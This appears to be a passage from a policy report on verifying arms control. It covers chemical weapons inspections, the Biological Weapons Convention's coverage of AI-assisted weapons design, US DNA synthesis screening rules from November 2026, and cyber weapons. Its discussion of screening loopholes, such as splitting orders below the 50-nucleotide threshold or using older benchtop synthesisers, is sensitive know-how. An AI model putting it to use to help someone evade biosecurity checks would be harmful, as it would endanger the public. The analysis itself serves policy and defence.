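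A state may also refuse to cooperate. Baker and colleagues note that the other parties could then presume it is hiding a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or the treaty could make the refusal itself a breach. The presumption can be wrong, as the United States discovered in Iraq after 2003.

### Chemical weapons inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets quantity thresholds that determine which factories inspectors can check. A state may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals, such as sarin, for research and other permitted purposes. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both mustard gas and some inks. A state must declare any plant that makes or uses more than one tonne of it a year, and inspectors can visit if the amount exceeds ten tonnes. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a First World War gas that manufacturers now use to make plastics. A state must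 declare any plant that produces more than 30 tonnes of it a year, and inspectors can visit if production exceeds 200 tonnes. These thresholds spare small users the paperwork, but a cheat could try to stay below them by spreading production across several small plants.

Between April 1997 and June 2014, OPCW inspectors made more than 5,500 visits in over 80 countries, according to the American Chemical Society. By then they had visited over 2,000 of the more than 5,000 industrial sites that states had declared. These routine inspections are cooperative and are meant to check that a state's declaration is accurate, so they are a poor way to find a factory that nobody declared.

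Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any state party can request a challenge inspection of any place in another party's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop the visit only if three quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours because the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. The accused state must give inspectors enough access to establish the facts, but it may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, for example by covering a machine or switching off computer screens. It can also keep them out of the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country.

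No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection in the 29 years since the convention took effect. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations in the early years but never asked for one. In its *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2026), the UK government accused Russia of using riot control agents against Ukrainian forces and called on the OPCW to identify those responsible. Identifying those responsible is a separate procedure from a challenge inspection, and it suits this case better because a visit to a Russian factory would not show who released gas at the front.

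Accusers probably have several reasons not to request an inspection. They must name a place, which may reveal a spy or what a satellite can detect. If inspectors find nothing, a guilty government can claim that they have cleared it. It could request a visit to the accuser's laboratories in return.

*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), a law journal article, argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018, after a chemical attack in Douma, instead of bombing Syrian sites. OPCW inspectors had visited one of those sites, the Barzah research centre, in 2017 and reported nothing suspicious, but in November 2018 they detected a Schedule 2 chemical there. Syria had still not explained the chemical's presence in July 2023, according to the United Nations' *Syria’s Chemical Weapons Declaration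 Still Inaccurate, Unfinished* (2023). Another inspection before the bombing might therefore have settled very little.

For a decade, the inspectors could tell that Syria's declaration had gaps, but they could not establish what was missing because the government did not give them full answers. After rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, the new government promised full cooperation. Syria had declared 26 sites, and the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons* (2025) reports that more than 100 others may have been involved in the chemical weapons program. Inspectors and the Syrian authorities have since found large quantities of undeclared weapons.

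Inspections also depend on states paying for them. By November 2026, members had failed to pay about €20 million, a quarter of the OPCW's annual budget, and its director-general had asked every division to pause operations from 1 December, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026). Greg Koblentz, a weapons expert quoted in The Straits Times' *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026), said the United States had paid only 20% of its €17 million contribution as of October.

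### False alarms and repeated visits

Inspectors cannot go everywhere, so they need signs of where to look. These signs can mislead when violations are rare. Suppose a treaty covers 10,000 laboratories, five of which secretly make weapons, and a screening method flags 95% of violators but also 2% of innocent laboratories. On average, it would flag about 200 innocent laboratories and about five violators.

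- It flags 4.75 of the five violators on average.
- It also flags 199.9 of the 9,995 innocent laboratories.
- Violators are therefore 4.75 of the 204.65 flagged laboratories, or about 2.3%.

A government that treated every flag as proof would accuse about 42 innocent laboratories for each guilty one. If it added a second check with the same error rates, and the two checks' errors were independent, about 53% of the laboratories flagged twice would be violators. But errors are often related, because the same feature of a vaccine laboratory may trigger both checks, so asking the laboratory what it is doing may be more informative than screening it again.

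False alarms would be a bigger problem for an AI service with millions of customers. If the same method screened ten million accounts, five of which belonged to people building weapons, it would flag about 200,000 innocent customers.

Suppose each inspection of a guilty site has a 10% chance of finding the violation. The chance that five inspections all fail is (0.9)^5, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 41%, not 50%. Reaching 90% would take 22 inspections. This assumes that the inspections are independent, which they are not if the weapons are behind the same false wall each time.

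The OPCW has usually planned about 240 industrial inspections a year. If it spread them evenly over 5,000 sites, it would visit each site about once every 20 years, so it visits riskier sites more often.

### When inspections expose a state's defences

More intrusive inspections would catch more violations, but an innocent state may have good reasons to refuse them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is the main obstacle to limits on weapons. In its model, one state could arm in secret and another wants to stop it. A deal has to be transparent enough to reveal cheating, but secure enough that the monitoring state doesn't learn so much about the other's defences that it would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal.

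The transparency requirement comes from comparing what a cheat could gain with what it could lose. In the simplest case, secret arming does not pay if:

> δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the extra value the two states together get from a deal, which is the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward. G is how much better off the cheating state would be with the new weapon than under punishment, k is the cost of arming, and δ is a number below 1 that makes future gains count for less than present ones. The left side is the reward the cheating state can expect to lose, and the right side is its expected gain. Better monitoring raises τ and therefore the left side, so cheating becomes unattractive once monitoring reaches a minimum level.

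The security requirement sets a maximum. No deal is possible if the minimum is higher than the maximum. For example, suppose that a state will keep its promise only if the chance of detection is at least 60%. Satellites alone provide 20%, visits to declared factories raise it to 45%, and visits to every military base raise it to 80%. If openness beyond the 50% level would show an enemy how to win a quick war, then every safe arrangement is too weak and every sufficient one is too dangerous. (These percentages are invented.)

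In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections revealed nothing else of military value, some deal would always be possible, even with imperfect monitoring and however tempting it was to cheat. The model assumes no false alarms, but Coe and Vaynman note that false alarms would make deals harder to sustain, because a state could keep its promise and still be punished.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest case of a deal that failed. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors' visits to presidential palaces and to the security office that had hidden the programmes, because the same office protected Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign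 of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. Other scholars have argued that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he still had such weapons, but Coe and Vaynman cite research by Koblentz that found no evidence for this.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, since spies could easily see a battleship under construction. They could not agree on limits for armies and air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and it did not want France to find out that Britain's promise of military help was worth little.

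The INF Treaty shows that better inspection methods can make a deal possible. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of Soviet missile facilities, but later decided that it could not accept such inspections of its own. The negotiators then settled on narrower access. A sensor at one factory would show whether a missile leaving it was banned, without revealing the design of permitted missiles. The Soviet leadership had also concluded that inspections would embarrass its generals more than they would weaken the country. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a trusted third party could similarly help by reporting only whether a state had complied.

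These cases are strong evidence that the trade-off matters, but not that it explains most failures of arms control. The arms races in the three periods that Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries, but those races also had other causes. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must first be seriously willing to make a deal, and without that willingness a clever sensor makes no difference.

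### Distinguishability and integration

In 2023 political scientists published a theory of which technologies make this trade-off severe. They scored 24 weapons technologies on two dimensions.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. When the uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look more closely.

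Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. The more widely they use it, the more unrelated secrets an inspector may see. The theory predicts four results:

- Limits are easiest when military uses are distinct and the technology has few uses, as with long-range missiles since about 1970.
- When the uses look alike but are few, states need close inspections and can often tolerate them. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, but a visit to it reveals little about a country's tanks.
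- When the uses are distinct but widespread, as with aircraft, states rely on their own intelligence or restrict where inspectors may go.
- When the uses look alike and are widespread, inspections have to be close and are also dangerous. Drones and modern space technology fall into this group, which the researchers call the dead zone.

A technology can move from one group to another. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze on missiles, partly because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos, and the space rockets had grown larger and stayed at well-known sites. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Coe and Vaynman attribute the agreement to better satellites, while the 2023 theory's explanation centres on the changes in the rockets. Both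 probably mattered, since the silos were easy to recognise only if they could be photographed.

Civilian and military space technology, by contrast, became harder to tell apart. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. When the superpowers discussed banning anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators wanted to include the American Space Shuttle, which the United States considered a civilian vehicle.

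The theory is a useful guide rather than a law, because the researchers assigned the scores themselves and only five technologies were in the dead zone. It also needs some adjustment for a treaty on AI misuse. The study covers biotechnology as a whole and discusses AI only briefly, so three of the placements below are this report's own.

| Technology | Can observers tell the uses apart? | How widely is it used? | Who made the placement |
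|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles | Yes, since about 1970 | Narrowly | The 2023 study |
| Dangerous pathogens | Rarely | Fairly narrowly, mostly in specialised laboratories | This report |
| Malware | Rarely, before someone uses it | Widely | The 2023 study, under cyber weapons |
| General-purpose AI models | No | Very widely | This report, in line with the study's forecast for military AI |
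| AI models specialised in biological design | Rarely | Fairly narrowly | This report |

Limits on pathogens are easier to verify than limits on biotechnology as a whole, which the study places in the dead zone. Smallpox is the easiest case because only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, may keep the live virus, so a stock anywhere else would be strong evidence of a violation. Anthrax is harder because it occurs in nature and many laboratories study it. In principle, states could accept close inspections of these laboratories, as they do for nuclear plants, but talks on a biological inspection system failed in 2001.

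Inspecting malware, unlike counting missiles, can also make the weapon useless. Many attack tools depend on software flaws that the software's maker does not know about. If an agency shows such a tool to inspectors, they could tell the maker, who would repair the flaw.

For general-purpose models, Scher and Thiergart say that physical access, such as inspectors in data centres, can often replace technical tools that do not exist yet. They are probably right about detection, but physical access makes the security problem worse, because the same data centre may hold a company's most valuable secrets and process data for a defence ministry. Better monitoring of the chips could reduce this exposure, but most of the methods need years of development.

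Specialised biological models look more promising, because inspecting one reveals little about the country's armed forces or other industries. But they are easy to copy, so inspecting the declared copy does not rule out others.

The researchers expect states to find controls on military AI impossible to verify. They suggest states could instead limit how people use such technologies and watch for the effects. A rule against attacking hospitals' computers fits this approach, because a hospital will notice when its systems stop working. But states can respond only after the damage is done. States might accept that for many cyber-attacks, but a pathogen could spread to several countries before anyone knew it had been released deliberately.

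## The biological weapons ban and AI assistance

The Biological Weapons Convention does not mention computers. Whether it covers help from an AI model depends on how states interpret general phrases in its first four articles.

### What the text covers

Article I prohibits states parties from developing biological agents for hostile purposes. A government that used an AI model to design a pathogen for its arsenal would violate this rule at some point, but the text does not define that point. Article I does not mention research, and a design that exists only as a computer file is not yet a biological agent, so the government could claim that its scientists were still doing research. At review conferences, held about every five years, the parties have agreed that Article I applies to all relevant scientific developments, but they have not specified when design work on a computer counts as development.

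In Article III, states promise not to transfer the agents, weapons and equipment that Article I describes "to any recipient whatsoever". This probably does not cover an AI model, which is neither a biological agent nor equipment designed to spread one. But states also promise not "in any way to assist" another state, group of states or international organisation to make or acquire such weapons. A government would break this promise if it supplied a model to another country's biological weapons programme, knowing what it was for.

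The wording on assistance leaves out private groups and individuals. Read literally, it would allow a government to lend an AI model to terrorists. The parties have largely closed this gap by agreeing at review conferences that Article III covers recipients at the international, national and subnational levels. Resolution 1540 also forbids states to support such private groups.

A government that publishes an open-weight model for hospitals also makes it available to every weapons programme. Article III does not specify whether the helper must know about the weapon. Under the general law on state responsibility, a state is responsible for assisting a violation only if it knows the circumstances of that violation, so publication alone would probably not count as assistance. The government would have a weaker defence if its own tests had shown that the model was useful to weapon-makers.

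The relevant rule for a company that sells access to a model is Article IV, which requires each country to "prohibit and prevent" certain acts. The list follows Article I, so it includes developing and acquiring weapons but not assisting someone else. Countries that want to punish a helper must use their ordinary rules about accomplices or pass a special law. The American statute on biological weapons covers anyone who "knowingly assists a foreign state or any organization", so helping a lone individual falls under the general law on accomplices. In either case, prosecutors must show that the helper knew about the plan, which again excludes most companies.

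A person who asks a chatbot for instructions has not yet developed or acquired anything. The convention lets each country decide whether asking is a crime. Britain, for example, punishes people who collect information likely to be useful to a terrorist, unless they have a reasonable excuse. Other countries may have to wait to prosecute until the person buys equipment or begins laboratory work.

The largest gap is that the parties have never agreed whether "prevent" requires a country to make AI companies test their models and refuse dangerous requests. Article X complicates this by giving parties a right to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information for peaceful purposes. A government that kept foreign biologists from using a capable model could expect complaints under that article.

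### Why the convention has no inspectors

The Soviet Union opposed on-site inspections during the convention's negotiation. The United States had renounced its own biological weapons in 1969 and thought they had little military value, so it was willing to accept a ban it could not check. The Soviet Union then secretly built an enormous weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and officials blamed contaminated meat. Investigators later mapped where the victims had been and found that the locations formed a line downwind from a military plant, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*.

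Biological weapons are harder to inspect than chemical ones. A chemical arsenal requires tonnes of ingredients, but bacteria multiply, so a government can keep a small sample and grow more when it wants a weapon. The equipment is also small and ordinary. In 1999 and 2000 a Pentagon project built a production plant in Nevada from commercially available parts, to find out whether terrorists or a hostile state could do the same without attracting attention. The staff used the plant to make a harmless substitute for anthrax.

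Drug companies had their own reasons to resist inspections. A company's most valuable secret may be the strain of microbe that makes its product, and an inspector could carry that strain away in a living sample.

In 1991 the parties asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study the scientific and technical aspects of verification. The group examined 21 possible measures, including satellite images, reviews of published papers, audits, interviews and sampling. It reported in 1993 that no single measure could reliably distinguish a forbidden programme from a permitted one, but that combinations could be useful.

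Negotiations on a binding protocol began in 1995. By spring 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a draft of about 200 pages. Under the draft, states would have had to declare their biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and certain vaccine plants. A new international organisation would have made short visits to randomly chosen declared sites, and could have investigated a suspicious outbreak or facility at a state's request.

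On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the draft protocol, even with changes. He argued that it would not make violations easier to detect, because a cheating state would work at a site it had not declared, and that it would put business and biodefence secrets at risk. The United States also feared that the protocol would weaken export controls, which several developing countries wanted it to limit.

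The draft's supporters, who included the European Union, expected random visits to make cheating more complicated, because a government could no longer use a declared plant as cover without some risk of exposure. They never claimed that the visits would catch every cheat. The draft's provisions on investigations covered undeclared sites. Supporters also pointed to the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors already visited chemical plants under rules that protected trade secrets.

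Both sides could cite Iraq, where UN inspectors found imports of about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient mixture for bacteria, far more than the country's hospitals could use. In July 1995, after months of questions, Iraq admitted it had produced biological agents. The case showed that inspectors could expose a biological programme by comparing trade records with a government's claims. But it took them four years, even though they had far stronger powers than inspectors would have had under the protocol, because Iraq had just lost a war.

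The American argument was strong against the routine visits but weaker against the investigations, which did not depend on a declaration. Without the protocol, a state that suspects a violation can consult the accused state or complain to the UN Security Council, but it cannot send international inspectors to a suspicious laboratory. The United States proposed national measures instead, such as stricter criminal laws. Later in 2001 it tried to end the negotiating group's mandate, and the talks have never resumed.

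Neither approach would necessarily have prevented the anthrax letters that autumn, which infected 22 people in the United States and killed five. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an American army biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial. The laboratory would have been a declared, legitimate site under the protocol.

Some people think technology has changed the case for inspections since then. Laboratories can now read an organism's full genetic sequence cheaply and compare it with known strains. The FBI used genetic differences to connect the spores in the letters with a particular flask, although a National Academies panel concluded in 2011 that the science alone could not prove where the spores came from. Software can also search far more trade data and published research than a team of inspectors could read.

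But biotechnology has also made a weapons programme easier to hide, since a laboratory can now do more work in less space and make some of its own DNA. The new methods help most once investigators have a sample or a suspicion and are less useful for finding a hidden laboratory, so they do not fully answer Mahley's objection.

### The Working Group since 2022

In 2022 the Ninth Review Conference set up a Working Group to strengthen the convention. Its subjects include compliance and verification, scientific developments, national laws and help for states after an attack. The group has 15 working days a year for four years and decides everything by consensus. The conference encouraged it to finish by the end of 2025, but it did not.

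According to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by the independent observer Richard Guthrie, there is clear consensus among the parties that the next review conference should create a separate group on compliance and verification, open to all parties. The group would study possible measures but would not be an inspectorate. The parties have yet to agree whether the measures should be legally binding.

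They also disagree about its scope. At the February 2026 session, the United States proposed that the new group concentrate on Articles I and II, which cover states' own weapons and the destruction of old stocks. Many delegations objected, some because they wanted to include Article X and others because they wanted to cover the remaining prohibitions. Giving a model to another country's weapons programme falls under Article III, so under the American proposal the group could have spent years on verification without examining the kind of violation that AI makes easier. In August the delegations accepted most of a compromise that borrows language from Article I, so how far the group covers Article III will depend on the final wording.

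The proposed scientific advice mechanism would be more directly useful. It would have a large Review Group and a smaller Reporting Committee of up to 25 experts, who would act as individuals, not government representatives. Temporary groups could study specific subjects. In February the delegations agreed that these groups should normally have 60 days' notice before meeting, but that their members could shorten this in urgent cases. In August they agreed that the mechanism should report to states every year and compile its findings for each review conference.

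A temporary group on AI could, for instance, review uplift trials and tell governments which results they should take seriously. Each government now depends on its own experts or on the companies' claims, and many delegations have only one person available. However, delegates could delay such a group by arguing over who may create it. Some want to leave this to the review conference, which could mean waiting five years. Others would let the annual meeting decide, or let a group go ahead if no state objects in writing.

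By the end of February's session, delegations had provisionally agreed on about 75% of the draft report. After the session from 17 to 21 August, the figure was 93.5%, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). These figures somewhat exaggerate the progress, because delegations settle the hardest passages last and no state has to keep to its agreements if the report as a whole fails.

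The most difficult dispute is about trade. Some importing countries want the right to challenge another state's refusal to sell them biological equipment or materials, while exporting countries want to keep that decision for themselves. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes this issue as deeply contested. The same disagreement troubled the protocol in 2001. If governments restrict access to biological AI models, the dispute is likely to extend to them.

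The Working Group also wants a fund to help poorer countries use biology peacefully. In August, almost everyone who spoke about who could contribute favoured including bodies that are not parties, such as the EU, but the United States objected. Some delegations insist that the fund and the scientific mechanism have equal weight in the package, so a delay to one can hold up the other.

CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that raised objections in recent sessions, while the vast majority supported the general direction. The United States was also alone or nearly alone on several points in 2026. It opposed references to balanced geographical and gender representation among the experts. It also wanted to delete a sentence on the Tianjin guidelines, a voluntary code for life scientists that China supports. China originally wanted the parties to "endorse" the guidelines and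 said it would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge".

The tenth and last session will run from 7 to 11 December 2026. An annual meeting from 14 to 16 December will then set the dates of the Tenth Review Conference, due in 2027. If the Working Group succeeds, the conference will receive a package containing the scientific mechanism, the cooperation fund, the new group on verification and more staff for the convention's small support unit. The chairman, Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, wants the conference to put parts of the package into effect immediately, because otherwise they might wait until the following conference in 2032.

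Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic about December but warned that without an agreement the process "risks imploding". Some delegates have privately suggested moving the work to another forum if that happens. CBW Events considers the 1925 Geneva Protocol the obvious choice. The Protocol covers only the use of weapons, so it could support investigations of suspected attacks and scientific advice for them, but it would be a poor basis for rules on someone who is still asking an AI model for help.

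### Trump's AI verification system

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention through an AI verification system that "everyone can trust". The speech gave almost no technical detail. *The Invisible Inspectors*, an essay in the American commentator's newsletter Malone News, reports that the State Department has since described specific uses for the system at diplomatic meetings in Geneva. The essay is a weak source for the diplomacy, and it gives the wrong year for the next review conference, but its list of functions is a reasonable guide to what such a system might do.

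The simplest function is to search public information. Software could read scientific papers, patents and funding records from many countries and flag laboratories whose work seems to be moving towards a weapon. It could also combine these with records of equipment purchases and DNA orders, automating the kind of comparison that exposed Iraq's growth medium in 1995.

AI could also look for biological evidence. It could scan public collections of genetic sequences for signs of engineering, or analyse samples from sensors that collect air and water. During an outbreak, simulations could help experts judge whether the disease was spreading as a natural one would. These methods all depend on access to the right data. A secret programme will not upload its sequences to a public collection, and nobody can place sensors inside a country without its permission. Lewis notes that remote verification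 of biological weapons is difficult without consent.

The convention's other weaknesses would also limit the system. States parties make no mandatory declarations, so the system would have little to compare its findings with. The parties have exchanged information on laboratories and outbreaks since the 1980s as a confidence-building measure, but in recent years only a little over half have submitted reports. If the system produced a suspicious result, no inspectors could visit the site to find out whether it was one of the many false alarms. An AI system could make inspectors much more efficient, but without them it would mainly produce unverified accusations.

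Governments would also find it difficult to trust each other's detection software. Russia accuses the United States of running suspicious military laboratories abroad, and would hardly accept the results of an American program that assessed Russian laboratories. The parties could reduce the problem by agreeing on the data and publishing the software, so that each government could run it and compare results. But publishing the software would also help violators learn what to avoid.

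By late 2026 the proposal had produced no agreed system. CBW Events reports that at the August session the United States raised questions about the phrase "legally-binding" in the passages on verification, and the reports describe no American draft for an AI system. UNN's *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons*, summarising Washington Post reporting, says the White House had about 30 biosecurity specialists at the end of the Biden administration. By August 2026 it relied on a handful, including a part-time employee of a research organisation and a junior fellow without access to classified information. The State Department or the intelligence agencies could still develop the idea, but the White House has few people to coordinate them.

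### How suppliers screen DNA orders

States could also control the supply of synthetic DNA and RNA, a related molecule, which is easier to observe than a laboratory's purpose. A dangerous genetic sequence on a computer is harmless until someone turns it into physical DNA or RNA. Many researchers order this material from specialised companies, which can check who is buying what. These checks are called gene-synthesis screening.

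An order usually goes through these steps:

1. Software compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins.
2. If it finds a worrying match, the supplier's staff look at the customer, the institution and the intended use.
3. They fill the order, delay it while they ask questions, or refuse it.

A match does not prove bad intent, because a vaccine developer may have a good reason to order a gene from a deadly virus. The supplier's second step is to check whether the customer has such a reason. In effect, the supplier applies the convention's purpose test to each customer, with more information than a distant inspector would have.

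Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace US nucleic acid screening to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Companies began to use screening software voluntarily a few years later. Many now belong to an industry group with a common protocol. Gammack, an executive at a DNA supplier, describes this arrangement as largely dependent on trust in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. He explains that screening costs money and sometimes means turning a customer away, so a rival that skips it may win the order.

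This is a cooperation problem like the ones between states, and responsible suppliers want the government to solve it with a rule that binds everyone. They would benefit commercially from such a rule, which is a reason to examine their claims about its cost, but it doesn't make their argument wrong. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also signed a June 2026 open letter in favour of mandatory screening, though the burden would fall mostly on DNA suppliers rather than on their companies.

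### The American rules of November 2026

In April 2024 the US government published a framework for nucleic acid synthesis screening and made following it a condition of federal research funding. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace it, according to ASPR's web page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and takes effect in stages until October 2027.

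Under the new policy, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must verify its customers, screen orders of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of a DNA or RNA sequence) and keep records for at least eight years. The same rule applies to benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* compares the policy with the 2024 framework.

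| Subject | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on suppliers | Mostly the suppliers' own statements | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests suppliers and screening services |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Screening services also report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI |
| Benchtop machines | Rules on their sale | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified screening service has not authorised |

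An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to supervise purchases.

The main gap is that the policy applies only to federally funded research. It does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and it does not require suppliers to screen their orders. A criminal is unlikely to hold a federal research grant, so NTI wants Congress to cover all suppliers, whoever the buyer is. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes one such bill, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026. A similar bill is before the House of Representatives.

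Experts told the journal Science about other weaknesses, according to 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thinks the 50-nucleotide minimum creates a loophole, because a buyer could split an order among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the rules apply only to new benchtop machines, while many older ones are already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy these back but does not require it. She adds that biologists can alter existing organisms without ordering a whole sequence, so even perfect screening would leave other ways to make a dangerous pathogen.

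AI-designed sequences may not resemble the known threats in the databases, so suppliers will have to keep updating their software. Much of this work falls to NIST, whose duties under the policy depend on available funding. Drew Endy of Stanford University regards the change from voluntary to verified screening as real progress, but told Science that the funding was uncertain.

### Screening as the subject of a treaty

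Other governments are working on similar rules. Biosecurity measures in the Biotech Act, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025, would require suppliers in the EU to screen orders for dangerous sequences and check their customers. They would also set rules for benchtop machines. The European Parliament and the member states must still adopt the proposal before it becomes law. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024, and New Zealand also has an initiative.

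These separate efforts may spread without a treaty. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American market requirements could lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening for economic reasons. A company in Singapore that wants to sell to American universities will have to become certified. The effect is much weaker for a supplier whose customers are all local, and will remain so unless Congress extends the rules beyond federal funding.

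China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. If only American companies screened their orders, a buyer could go to a supplier in a more permissive country. ChinaTalk therefore proposes putting screening on the agenda of the US-China talks on AI. It argues that neither country has a strong reason to object, because screening protects both and barely affects AI development.

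A screening treaty would also be easier to verify than most limits in this field. NIST plans to test American suppliers by trying to get past their defences, and an international body could do the same in other countries by placing test orders. These tests would show whether suppliers followed the rules, and would reveal little about a country's armed forces. Inspectors would not need to enter vaccine plants or take samples, so the objections that defeated the 2001 protocol would be weaker.

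The treaty would need to require parties to license every supplier, whoever its customers are, and to set up a way for suppliers or governments to share warnings about divided orders. Like the Montreal Protocol, which restricts trade with states outside the agreement, it could forbid imports of DNA from unlicensed suppliers. Parties would also have to decide what to do about older benchtop machines. They could require owners to register them and manufacturers to stop supplying chemicals for machines without a screening lock, although some owners could probably get the chemicals elsewhere.

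Negotiators would still have to solve two problems. The first is secrecy, because customers' sequences can be commercially valuable and a full public list of dangerous sequences could help an attacker. The second is how to treat government laboratories. A biodefence programme may want to order sensitive material without telling a foreign supplier, but a general exemption for governments would let a state weapons programme avoid the checks.

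States could start without a new treaty by agreeing at the 2027 review conference that the "necessary measures" under Article IV include mandatory screening of DNA orders. Many parliaments would still have to pass a law to carry this out. The agreement would need consensus, including from the governments that argued in 2026 over whether to "endorse" or "acknowledge" a voluntary code.

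## Limits on cyber-attack between states

Limits on cyber-attack rest mainly on promises between governments that also spy on each other. This is because a government can write a cyber weapon on its own computers, without going through a supplier that could refuse, as a DNA supplier can refuse a suspicious order.

### Why states cannot count cyber weapons

*An Inspection Regime for Cyber Weapons* (Roguski, 2021) divides a cyber weapon into three elements. The propagation method carries the code to its target, perhaps in an email attachment or on a USB stick. The exploit uses a flaw in the target's software to get in. The payload then does what the attacker wants, such as copying files, scrambling them or stopping a machine.

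A spy and a saboteur can use the same exploit and the same propagation method, and change only the payload. A government that has broken into a foreign electricity company can copy its engineering drawings or shut off the power. A ban on tools for breaking in would therefore end much of modern espionage, which no major power has offered to give up.

Counting cyber weapons also fails, because inspectors cannot confirm that a program is gone. They can watch a state destroy a missile, but a state that deletes a malicious program may still have a copy on a memory stick. Borghard and Lonergan (2018), in *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?*, add that the number of programs is a poor guide to a country's strength, because some work against only one system. The skill of its hackers would be a better measure, but a treaty can hardly limit skill. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI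 says a cyber weapon would most likely be obsolete before it reached an official list of banned programs.

Inspectors would need access to every government network, because a state can store code on any of them. An inspection would make the weapons useless by exposing the flaws they rely on. Borghard and Lonergan point out that it would also reveal weaknesses in the inspected networks, which could help with a later attack.

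States could check each other's compliance by spying, as they did with missiles. But satellites can photograph missile silos from orbit, while monitoring a cyber programme requires breaking into its network. The state being monitored may be unable to tell whether the intruder is checking compliance or preparing an attack, so the monitoring could start the kind of crisis the treaty was meant to prevent.

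Defenders need the same tools as attackers, so the export controls on intrusion software ended up with many exceptions. Governments also keep some software flaws secret for their own use. Roguski reports that even states with a policy of telling manufacturers about flaws disclose only around 90% of those they find. In 2017 Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, described calls for immediate disclosure as "tantamount to unilateral disarmament".

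Some people think these obstacles are temporary. The National Interest's *Why Cyber Arms Control Is Not a Lost Cause* argues that nuclear arms control looked just as hopeless in 1946, when the United States thought that only a supranational authority over uranium could prevent cheating. But nuclear limits became possible partly because satellites could count missiles from outside a country, and nobody has found an equivalent for code.

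In his dissertation, the computer scientist Thomas Reinhold looks for technical substitutes, including a way for rival states to reduce their stocks of software flaws together. A program could compare the states' secret lists of flaws and reveal only those on both, which the governments would then report to the manufacturers. Neither state would lose a weapon that the other did not already have. However, a state could leave its best flaws off the list, so the method could shrink the stocks without showing how large they were.

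### Limits on capability, targets and conduct

A cyber agreement can limit what states possess, what they attack or how they behave. The choice largely determines what other states can observe.

| Limit | Example | What outsiders can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | No tools for shutting down power grids | Almost nothing until someone uses them |
| Target | No attacks on hospitals, power grids or nuclear command systems | The damage, if there is any, but often not who caused it |
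| Conduct | No malware that spreads out of control | The spread, as it reaches other countries |
| Conduct | No theft of secrets for commercial advantage | Sometimes the theft, rarely its purpose |
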